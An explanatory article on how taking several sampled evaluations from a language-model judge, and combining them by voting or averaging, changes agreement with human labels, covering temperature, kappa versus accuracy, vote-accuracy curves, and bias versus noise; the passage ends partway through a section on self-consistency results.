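# How the number of sampled explanations affects the accuracy of an AI judge

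## What it means to sample a judge several times

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually other models' answers to users' questions. Developers turned to judges because human evaluators are slow and expensive, and because a request such as "write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii" has no answer key for a program to check against. But the same judge with the same prompt may score an answer 8 out of 10 on one run and 6 on the next. Sampling a judge several times means repeating the evaluation and combining the results into one verdict, in the hope that it matches human opinion more often than a single run would.

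The idea came from question answering. In 2022, researchers had a model write several chains of reasoning and took the most frequent final answer, a method they named self-consistency. The idea reached judges a year later, when Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) first circulated *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They had a judge write several evaluations of the same two answers and averaged the scores.

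### Scoring one answer, comparing two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two common formats. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a score, typically from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The prompt in either format can also include a reference solution.

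Scoring answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs when there are many answers. If ten models answer one question, the judge has ten answers to score but 45 pairs to compare. However, two answers of slightly different quality may both receive an 8, while a judge that sees them side by side can often tell which is better. Some set-ups combine the formats by showing the judge both answers and asking for a score for each, and the answer with the higher score wins.

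### Why the same prompt gives different verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature $T$ is a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

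Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token is "8" with probability 60% and "7" with probability 40%. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. At temperature zero, the software by convention always takes the most probable token. Above zero, either token can be drawn. Each token also changes the probabilities of those after it, so two evaluations that differ in their first sentence can end in different scores.

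In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), researchers ran a judge five times on each of 30 items at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an item's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The five-score averages still ranked the items about equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88 between the averages and the levels the researchers had assigned.

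Setting the temperature to zero does not make a judge fully repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Ayyagari suggests, but did not test, that the likely causes are in the serving hardware and software. Rounding differs when a server processes requests in different batches, and some models route a request through different components depending on what else is in the batch.

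### Evidence chains, and why the explanation comes first

An evidence chain is a written evaluation, sampled from a judge, that ends in a score or a verdict. The letter *k* stands for the number of evidence chains the judge produces for the same item under the same prompt, so a single run has *k* = 1.

The order of the parts inside a chain matters because the model writes from left to right. If the prompt asks for the score first, the score cannot depend on the explanation, which can only justify it afterwards. An early template that many evaluations copied asked for the scores first. When Wang, Li and colleagues reversed the order, still with a single sample, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 52.6% with ChatGPT as the judge and from 52.7% to 56.5% with GPT-4. The test had only 80 questions, so the GPT-4 gain amounts to about three of them.

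Asking for the explanation before the score also makes repeated sampling more useful. One sample may base its score on a factual error and another on clarity, and the combined verdict draws on both. If the score comes first, the explanation can't affect it, so *k* samples are just *k* draws of a number.

Other evidence suggests that writing an explanation first can make a judge less accurate. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the probabilities that a judge assigned to every possible score, instead of taking one score. Writing an explanation first narrowed that distribution. For GPT-4o grading single answers on one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the mean of the distribution as the score, judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.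 When the judge had to name a winner outright, explaining first usually helped. But their judges wrote only one explanation per prompt, always choosing the most probable token. Sampling several explanations adds variation that this design leaves out, so the result gives more reason to doubt a score based on one explanation than an average over many.

### One pair of answers, three samples

In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to leave a cast-iron pan soaking overnight. Answer 1 is short. It says no, because the pan will rust, and recommends washing it, drying it and wiping on a little oil. Answer 2 also says no, explains how the protective layer of baked-on oil forms and gives a five-step cleaning routine, but for stubborn food it recommends the dishwasher, which would strip that layer.

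The prompt contains the question, both answers and the criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It then tells the judge to write an explanation and, after it, a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The evaluator sends this prompt three times at temperature 1, each time in a fresh conversation. (Three evaluations in one conversation would not be independent, since the second would build on the first.) The judge returns three evidence chains:

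| Sample | Content of the explanation | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praises the detail of Answer 2, with no mention of the dishwasher | 7 | 9 | Answer 2 |
| 2 | Treats the dishwasher advice as a serious error | 8 | 5 | Answer 1 |
| 3 | Mentions the dishwasher advice as a minor flaw | 8 | 7 | Answer 1 |
| Mean | | 7.67 | 7.00 | Answer 1 |

An aggregation rule combines the three results into one. Answer 1 wins by 7.67 to 7.00 under the mean and by two to one under a majority vote, though the two rules can disagree in other cases. An evaluator who stopped after the first sample would have reported the opposite result.

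All three samples showed Answer 1 first, so averaging them does not remove any preference the judge has for the first position. The usual remedy is a position swap, which means taking three more samples with Answer 2 first and averaging all six scores for each answer. The preference can be large. With GPT-4 as the judge, Wang, Li and colleagues got conflicting results on 37 of 80 questions when they exchanged the two answers. Their "*k* = 3" with a swap takes six evaluations, because *k* counts the samples in each order. Two published values of *k* are comparable only if both count samples per order or both count samples in total.

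### Accuracy, kappa and stability

Evaluators call a judge "reliable" based on three different measurements, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's final verdict matches a reference label, usually a human one. It is the most direct of the measures, but it depends heavily on how ties are treated. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time when ties counted as an outcome and 85% of the time when ties were dropped. Two humans agreed with each other 63% and 81% of the time, respectively. An accuracy of 85% therefore means little without knowing which votes were counted. Human labels that disagree this often also limit how high any judge could score.

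Cohen's kappa is agreement between two sets of labels after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which is the accuracy when one of the two sets is the reference, and $p_e$ is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters* that the numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

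Suppose a judge and a human each mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The counts below come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), with the labels changed to fit a judge.

| Mix of answers | Both say acceptable | Only the judge does | Only the human does | Neither does | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
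| Mostly acceptable | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| Nearly all acceptable | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the "mostly acceptable" row, the judge accepts 90 answers and the human accepts 85. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, since the judge rejected only five of the 15 answers the human rejected. A program that accepted everything would also reach 85% accuracy on these answers, but its kappa would be zero.

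Real judges show the same pattern. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen models mark answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. One of them, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa. The same gap can appear when two AI judges are compared with each other. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict on 90.8% of items but had a kappa of 0.45, which implies that they would have agreed on about 83% by chance.

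Shankar and Bangdiwala consider kappa's sensitivity to the mix of labels a defect and recommend a different statistic. The problem is manageable when choosing *k*, because one sample and five are compared on the same items and the same human labels, so a change in kappa comes from the judge. Comparing kappas across datasets is riskier because the mix of labels may differ.

A paper's accuracy and kappa may also describe different sets of items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports an accuracy of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench. Those two numbers fit the kappa formula only if chance agreement was 69%, but three labels as balanced as the paper describes would give about 33%. The accuracy figure leaves out the items that people called ties, which probably explains much of the mismatch.

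Stability is how often the same judge returns the same verdict when someone repeats the evaluation. It requires no human labels, so it is easy to measure and tempting to report on its own. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured the opposite, the flip rate, which is the share of repeats that differ from the most common verdict. Over 50 repeats on each of 29 pairs of closely matched answers, the average flip rate at temperature 1 was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, with ten repeats, it fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Flip rates varied widely across pairs. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on more than a quarter of the pairs, but flipped on more than 20% of repeats for another quarter. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so the temperature-1 figures reflect both random sampling and position preference, and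 probably overstate the effect of sampling alone.

A stable judge can be consistently wrong. If nine samples in ten favour the worse answer, repeated runs will nearly always agree with one another and disagree with the human label. Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for both stability and position bias, Qwen 3 8B came close to this extreme. It had the highest test-retest reliability of the group, 0.992, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would have chosen it half the time. Its kappa was 0.29 on JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct labels.

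### More judgements or more answers

Work on judges uses the letter *k* in two ways that are easy to confuse. When a judge is sampled several times, *k* is the number of times it evaluates the same answer. In best-of-*k* selection, *k* is the number of different answers a model writes to one question before a judge picks one to keep, and the judge might evaluate each answer only once.

Results about one kind of *k* do not apply to the other. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed the selection problem mathematically and found that when the judge is sufficiently misaligned, adding candidate answers beyond an optimal number makes the selected answer worse. Tests with Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, with a Mistral model as the judge, matched the prediction qualitatively. Extra candidates can do harm because the highest-scoring answer is selected, and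 a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that the judge overrates. Averaging repeated judgements of one answer does not involve picking the highest score.

A system can sample both candidate answers and judgments of each answer. If it writes four candidates and scores each one three times, it makes twelve evaluations, but *k* = 3 because *k* counts the judgments per candidate. Raising *k* to six gives each candidate a steadier score, while raising the number of candidates to eight gives the judge more answers to choose from, including more that it might overrate.

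## Why extra samples help at first and then stop helping

Raising *k* makes the judge's verdict more consistent, which improves accuracy on items where the judge is usually right and lowers it on items where the judge is usually wrong. How much voting improves overall accuracy, and when extra samples stop helping, therefore depends on the mix of items in the test set.

### The chance that a majority is right

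In a pairwise comparison where the judge may not declare a tie, an item's success rate, *q*, is the probability that one sample picks the answer that matches the human label. If an evaluator takes three samples, all three are right with probability $q^3$, and exactly two are right with probability $3q^2(1-q)$, because the wrong vote can come first, second or third. The majority is right in both cases. At *q* = 0.6, the probability of a correct majority is therefore 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, almost five percentage points higher than with one sample.

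The same count works for any odd *k*:

$$P_k(q) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{k-j}$$

Here *j* is the number of correct votes, and the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to arrange *j* correct votes among *k*. Averaging $P_k(q)$ over the items in a test set gives the vote-accuracy curve, which is accuracy as a function of the number of votes. With one vote, $P_1(q) = q$, so the curve starts at the average success rate.

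The formula holds if samples on the same item are independent once *q* is fixed. Separate conversations with the same prompt and settings should meet that condition, and Bay and Yearick (2026) found in *When More Sampling Hurts* that they nearly do in question answering. They analysed a small Llama model's repeated attempts at 500 mathematics problems across five separate sessions. The model's success rate on each problem varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce, and the estimated correlation was 0.0007. Samples that are independent in this sense can still fail together, because they share a model, a prompt and an item.

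### What two more votes change

Two extra votes can reverse a majority only if the existing vote was as close as possible. Let $m = (k+1)/2$ be the number of votes that makes a majority of *k*. If $m-1$ votes were right, the majority was wrong by a single vote, and two more correct votes rescue it. If exactly *m* were right, two more wrong votes overturn a correct majority. Subtracting the probability of the harmful reversal from that of the helpful one gives the change in accuracy on the item:

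$$P_{k+2}(q) - P_k(q) = \binom{k}{m}\,[q(1-q)]^m\,(2q-1)$$

This identity appears in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024). *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) builds a complete classification of voting curves on it. The sign depends only on the last factor, so every extra pair of votes helps if *q* is above one half and hurts if it is below.

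Each extra pair of votes also has a smaller effect than the one before. At *q* = 0.95, the first three pairs add 4.3, 0.6 and 0.1 percentage points, so votes after the fifth add little. At *q* = 0.6, they add 4.8, 3.5 and 2.8 points, and the gains continue for dozens of votes.

As *k* grows, the share of correct votes on an item approaches *q*. The majority is almost surely right if *q* is above one half, almost surely wrong if *q* is below one half, and still right only half the time if *q* is exactly one half. With unlimited votes, accuracy on a test set is the share of items with *q* above one half, plus half the share of any items with *q* exactly one half.

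The curve starts at the average of *q* and ends at the share of items with *q* above one half, which can be very different. Suppose one judge is always right on three quarters of the items and always wrong on the rest, while another has a 75% chance of being right on every item. Both score 75% with a single vote. With three votes, the first still scores 75%, but the second scores 84.4%, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more votes are added. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that a second labelled run can distinguish judges with the same single-run accuracy, and uses pairs of samples to put bounds on the whole curve.

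Liu also had small models make yes-or-no judgments and found cases close to both extremes. When Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a sentence answered a question, using five votes raised accuracy by at most 0.17 points at any of three temperatures. When Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions were duplicates at a temperature of 2.0, the gain was 2.57 points. But the high temperature had also lowered Llama's single-vote accuracy, so part of the gain only made up for that loss.

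### A worked example with 100 items

Suppose a test set has 60 items with *q* = 0.95, 25 with *q* = 0.6 and 15 with *q* = 0.2. The table shows how many items in each group the majority gets right on average.

| Votes | 60 items, *q* = 0.95 | 25 items, *q* = 0.6 | 15 items, *q* = 0.2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.00 | 15.00 | 3.00 | 75.0% |
| 3 | 59.57 | 16.20 | 1.56 | 77.3% |
| 5 | 59.93 | 17.06 | 0.87 | 77.9% |
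| 15 | 60.00 | 19.67 | 0.06 | 79.7% |
| Unlimited | 60.00 | 25.00 | 0.00 | 85.0% |

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 2.3 points. The largest gain, 2.6 items, comes from items that a single sample gets right with probability 0.95, where voting corrects occasional slips. The 0.6 items add 1.2. The 0.2 items lose 1.4, because a single sample sometimes gets such an item right by luck, and a majority of three does so less often.

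Going from three votes to five raises accuracy by a net half a point. Accuracy on the 0.95 items is already close to its maximum, and the loss on the 0.2 items nearly offsets the gain on the 0.6 items. An evaluator who compared three votes with five might conclude that accuracy had levelled off.

Overall accuracy keeps rising between five votes and fifteen. Items with a 0.6 chance of a correct vote add 2.6 points, while items with a 0.2 chance, which have little accuracy left to lose, subtract 0.8. Each extra pair of votes adds close to 0.4 points throughout this range. Returns diminish for every single item, but they need not diminish for a mixture, because losses on some items can fade sooner than gains on others.

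The remaining gain takes many more votes, though. Nearly all of the 5.3 points between fifteen votes and the limit come from the 0.6 items. Accuracy reaches about 83% at 51 votes and 84.5% at 101. Few evaluators would collect a hundred judgments per item for those points, so in practice a plateau is usually the point where the gain no longer justifies more votes, well before accuracy reaches its limit.

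### Curves that turn around

Accuracy can also peak and then decline. In one of Liu's constructed test sets, 70% of the items have *q* = 0.9 and 30% have *q* = 0.4. Accuracy is 75% with one vote, 78.6% with three and 78.9% with five. By then the judge is almost always right on the 0.9 items, but it keeps getting worse on the 0.4 items. Accuracy falls to 76.4% at fifteen votes and just below 75% at 23, and it approaches 70% as the number of votes grows.

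For a set with only two levels of difficulty, the identity above gives the location of the peak. Let *a* be the share of easy items, with success rate $p_1$ above one half, and let $p_2$ below one half be the success rate of the hard ones. Extra votes stop paying when the gain on the easy items no longer exceeds the loss on the hard ones. Setting the two equal and solving for the number of votes gives the formula of Chen and colleagues:

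$$k^* \approx 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{a}{1-a}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

For Liu's set the formula gives 4.6, and the nearest odd number, five, is the true peak. The formula applies when accuracy rises at first and the success rates on hard items are closer to one half than those on easy items. Real test sets have a range of success rates, so the formula is mainly useful for explaining why a peak occurs. Chen and colleagues saw a peak when they took votes among GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice physics questions. When they separated the questions by difficulty, more votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the hard ones.

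An early decline in accuracy, like an early gain, may reverse as votes are added. In another of Liu's sets, equal numbers of items have *q* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.6, and the judge always gets the remaining 58% right. Accuracy falls from 75% with one vote to 73.8% with five, then rises towards 79.2%. It falls at first because extra votes lower accuracy on the 0.2 items faster than they raise it on the 0.6 items.

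### Why a fourth vote adds nothing

With two votes and a coin flip to break ties, the verdict is right if both votes are right, or if they split and the coin lands well:

$$q^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2q(1-q) = q$$

Two votes are exactly as accurate as one. Every even number of votes is likewise no more accurate than the odd number just below it, so four votes do no better than three, and six no better than five.

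Liu gives a short proof that an even number of votes, with ties broken by a coin flip, is exactly as accurate as one fewer vote. The proof works by deleting one vote at random. If one side was ahead, it led by at least two votes, so it still wins. If the vote was tied, the deletion breaks the tie, and each side is equally likely to lose a vote. Deleting a vote therefore has the same effect as flipping a coin for ties, and it leaves an ordinary vote with one fewer sample.

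Breaking a tie with the first sample's verdict gives the same expected accuracy as a coin flip. If ties count as errors instead, two votes are right with probability $q^2$. For an item with *q* = 0.6, adding a second vote would then appear to lower accuracy from 60% to 36%. A published curve that zigzags between odd and even values of *k* may only reflect how ties were counted.

### How fast the remaining error shrinks

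On a single item, the chance that a vote misses the judge's most common verdict falls exponentially with the number of votes. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, derived the rate. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the most common verdict and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. After *x* votes, the chance of returning anything but the most common verdict is at most about

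$$e^{-mx}, \qquad m = \left(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2}\right)^2$$

They call *m* the margin (unrelated to the *m* that counted votes above). For a two-way verdict, the runner-up has probability $1 - p_1$, so the margin is 0.56 at *q* = 0.95, where the bound halves with every 1.2 extra votes, and 0.02 at *q* = 0.6, where it halves with every 34. An item at *q* = 0.2 has a margin of 0.2 and also settles fairly quickly, but on the wrong verdict.

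To test the bound, Feng and colleagues drew 100 samples per question for several combinations of model and question set, then compared each question's margin with how fast its voting error fell. In the four combinations they highlight, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1.00. The error generally fell somewhat faster than the bound requires.

The decline is much slower over a whole test set. After *x* votes, the unsettled items are roughly those with a margin below 1/*x*. When an item's success rate $q$ is near one half, the margin of a two-way verdict is about $2(q - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, so the unsettled items are those with a success rate within $1/\sqrt{2x}$ of one half. This band runs from 0.25 to 0.75 with about 8 votes, from 0.375 to 0.625 with 32, and from about 0.44 to 0.56 with 128. Each quadrupling of the votes halves the width of the band, and it also halves the number of unsettled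 items if success rates are spread fairly evenly around one half.

This is a power law: the remaining error is proportional to $x^{-1/2}$. Feng and colleagues get it by averaging $e^{-mx}$ over the distribution of margins, and they show that several broad families of test sets have enough items with tiny margins to produce it. If voting could still remove eight points of error after five votes, about four would remain after 20 votes and two after 80. An exponential decline returns only if the test set has no items close to one half. (Feng and colleagues also use margins to design a method that gives uncertain items more samples.)

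Their theory covers only items on which the most common answer is correct. When they measured full test sets, error followed a power law on free-response questions but often rose and fell on multiple-choice ones. They hypothesize that wrong answers to free-response questions are spread over many values, while those to multiple-choice questions are concentrated on a few options and can outvote the right one.

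At a given success rate, a judge choosing between two answers benefits least from extra votes, because every wrong vote goes to the same rival. Liu's analysis of three-way verdicts includes a case where the correct verdict has probability 0.4. If all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the verdict from three votes is right 35.2% of the time, and accuracy falls toward zero as more votes are added. If the wrong votes divide evenly between two alternatives, the verdict from three votes is right 42.4% of the time, and accuracy rises toward 100%. For a judge that may also declare a tie, the success rate of a single vote is therefore not enough to predict how accuracy changes with more votes.

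The same difference limits what evaluators can conclude from Bay and Yearick's estimate that voting settles "within a few dozen draws". In their data from the small Llama model, at least one of 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. They call the gap between these figures the identifiability gap. It represents problems the model can solve but voting cannot pick out the solution to. Voting had come close to its 45% ceiling by about 64 attempts.

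Yet the model's success rate was above one half on only 20% of those problems. More than half of the accuracy that voting achieved came from problems where the right answer won with less than half of the votes because the wrong votes were split among several answers. This can't happen when a judge chooses between two verdicts, because all the wrong votes go to the same one. "A few dozen" is a reasonable estimate of how many samples help in free-response mathematics, but for a judge the number depends on how many items it gets right close to half the time. In the 100-item example above, accuracy still rises by almost five points between 15 votes and 101.

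### Bias and noise in averaged scores

Averaging scores leads to a similar ceiling. Let *h* be the human score for an item, *μ* the average score the judge would give over endless repeats, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single score around *μ*. The difference $b = \mu - h$ is the judge's bias on that item. The error of an average of *k* scores, $\bar{S}_k - h$, is the sum of a random part, $\bar{S}_k - \mu$, and the fixed part *b*. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because the random part is as likely to pull the score up as down in expectation, and the variance of a mean of *k* independent scores is $\sigma^2/k$. That leaves

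$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{S}_k - h)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Extra samples shrink only the noise term. The second sample removes half of the original noise variance, the third removes another sixth of it, and the tenth removes about 1%. In general, the *k*th sample removes a fraction $1/(k(k-1))$ of the original variance. An even number of samples is not a disadvantage here, so averaging two scores is better than using one.

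Yagubyan's repeated scoring of the same answers gives a realistic noise level. The variance within a question was 0.359, a standard deviation of 0.60 points. The table combines this noise with two invented levels of bias. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Samples | Noise variance left | Typical error with a bias of 0.2 | Typical error with a bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
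| 1 | 0.359 | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.47 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.40 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.33 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Three samples cut the typical error by more than a third with the small bias, but ten samples cut it by only an eighth with the large one. The noise still matters when answers are close in quality. Yagubyan found average gaps of 0.19 to 0.36 points between competing answers, while a single score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Averaging ten scores narrows that margin to about 0.37.

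Measurements of real judges suggest that bias often contributes more to their error than noise does. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 977 Portuguese-language exam essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Variation between repeats made up 7.8% of the total variance in scores, while differences in the judges' overall harshness made up 16.7% and disagreements between judges over particular essays another 14.3%. The harshest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored essays 189 points below the human scores on average, and its typical error with three samples was 243 points. If its noise was typical of the group, that error would have been about 246 points with one sample and about 242 with unlimited samples. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that published one rating per essay, so some of the error may come from the human graders, and more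 samples from the judge would not remove it.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, contains a similar comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. When one judge scored the same output ten times, the standard deviation averaged between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the quality being scored. The standard deviation across three different judges averaged between 0.100 and 0.221. Judges whose long-run averages differ cannot all match the human score, so at least one must be biased.

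Bias can also come from the prompt. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) looked at 26 factually correct answers that a dataset had marked wrong because they did not match its list of reference answers. Judges given only the list scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average. Judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Repeating the evaluation with the incomplete list would have made the average scores more precise without correcting the bias.

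People who average their own guesses run into the same limit. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, studied 1.2 million guesses from casino visitors about the number of objects in a large container. The squared error of one person's average over *t* guesses followed the curve *a*/*t* + *b*, where *b* is the error that averaging does not remove. After correcting for improvement with practice, they estimated that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.5 different people.

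They calculate that figure as one plus the ratio of the noise within a person to the variance of bias between people. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for Sunkavalli's essay scores. Unlimited samples from one judge in that group would be about as accurate as one sample each from 1.2 judges, and neither approach would reduce an error that all the judges share.

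## What voting over sampled reasoning gains on question answering

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, worked mainly with questions that have one correct answer, such as arithmetic problems. They wrote a prompt with worked examples (eight for most arithmetic tests) that show the reasoning before the answer, then sampled 40 responses to each question, at temperature 0.7 for the largest model. A program extracted the answer from each response and returned the most frequent one, regardless of the reasoning.

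One of their questions is how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first comes after 20 miles and the second comes 15 miles before the end. When PaLM-540B, a Google model, always took the most probable token, it subtracted 20 from 60, left out the second stop and answered 40. One sampled response subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both gave 25. The researchers hypothesized that different lines of correct reasoning can lead to the same answer, while incorrect ones are less likely to do so.

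### From one response to forty

On GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, voting over 40 responses raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy rose from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA-137B, an older Google model, and from 4.1% to 7.3% for the much smaller UL2-20B.

The 56.5% is not the accuracy of one sampled response. It comes from always taking the most probable token, which can be more accurate than a single random sample. Results for UL2-20B on two other tests, AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps), show the difference:

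| Responses | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token, no sampling | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| 1 sampled | 19.7% | 9.5% |
| 5 sampled | 24.9% | 11.3% |
| 10 sampled | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| 40 sampled | 26.9% | 15.0% |

On AQuA, voting gained 7.2 points over one sampled response but only 3.3 over the run without sampling. The smaller gain is the relevant one for an evaluator who normally runs a judge at temperature zero.

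Wang, Wei and colleagues also plotted LaMDA-137B's accuracy at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 responses. Accuracy kept improving up to 40, but in most cases it levelled off quickly, and they suggested starting with five or ten responses to get most of the gain. UL2-20B's results on AQuA fit that advice, since five responses gave 5.2 points of the 7.2-point gain. On MultiArith, though, ten responses gave only about half of the gain. The figures for five and ten responses are rough, because the standard deviation between runs was up to 2.6 points.

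### How a higher starting accuracy shrinks the gain

Three years later, voting added much less. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points from voting over 20 responses instead of using one. On the mathematics test MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one response, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The 15 responses used about 15 times as many tokens as one. Both gains came from very few questions. Flash-Lite answered 250 questions, so its gain amounts to one more correct answer.

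Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 98%, so it could gain at most two points, while PaLM-540B could gain 43.5 on GSM8K. Voting removed 80% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors (1.6 of 2 points) and 41% of PaLM-540B's (17.9 of 43.5). Voting can therefore correct many of a strong model's remaining errors even when the gain in points is small. But sampling 15 responses takes the same amount of compute however few errors there are to remove.

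Loo also found that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten responses and declined slightly beyond 15. Loo attributes the decline to noise on problems that the model already solves reliably. That would not explain a decline under a majority vote, because extra votes make the verdict on such problems more accurate, but Loo instead had a second model read the responses and pick the most consistent answer. This second model may have made more mistakes when it had more to read. The decline could also come from hard problems on which a wrong answer is the most common, or from chance, since the set had 250 problems.

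Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of starting accuracy more cleanly by comparing models with themselves. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning beforehand, and nothing else about the model changes. On MATH-500, one response and a vote of eight gave these results:

| Model | Reasoning | 1 response | 8 responses | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
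|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |

With reasoning turned on, voting added about a third as many points but removed nearly the same share of the errors. That share ranged from 17% to 32% on this test across the eight model configurations in the study. On harder tests, voting can add more points for models with reasoning than for models without it. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, it added 9.2 points for models with reasoning and 4.7 for those without.

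More samples may not remove reasoning models' errors, even when there are many. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 problems from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was missing from all 16 responses 57% of the time and had appeared but lost the vote the other 43%.

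Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the original answer if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. This happened rarely, and never when they required seven to agree. When the first vote was wrong, the new responses usually did not agree on any answer.

### How the total can rise while most problems get worse

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how voting changed accuracy on each question as well as overall. The test was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models without special training in reasoning answered every question at least 64 times. Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one response with that of a vote over 64 responses.

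| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 1 response | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy with 64 responses | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Problems that lost accuracy | 112 of 198 (56.6%) | 130 of 198 (65.7%) |
| Largest loss on one problem | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one problem | 66 points | 70 points |

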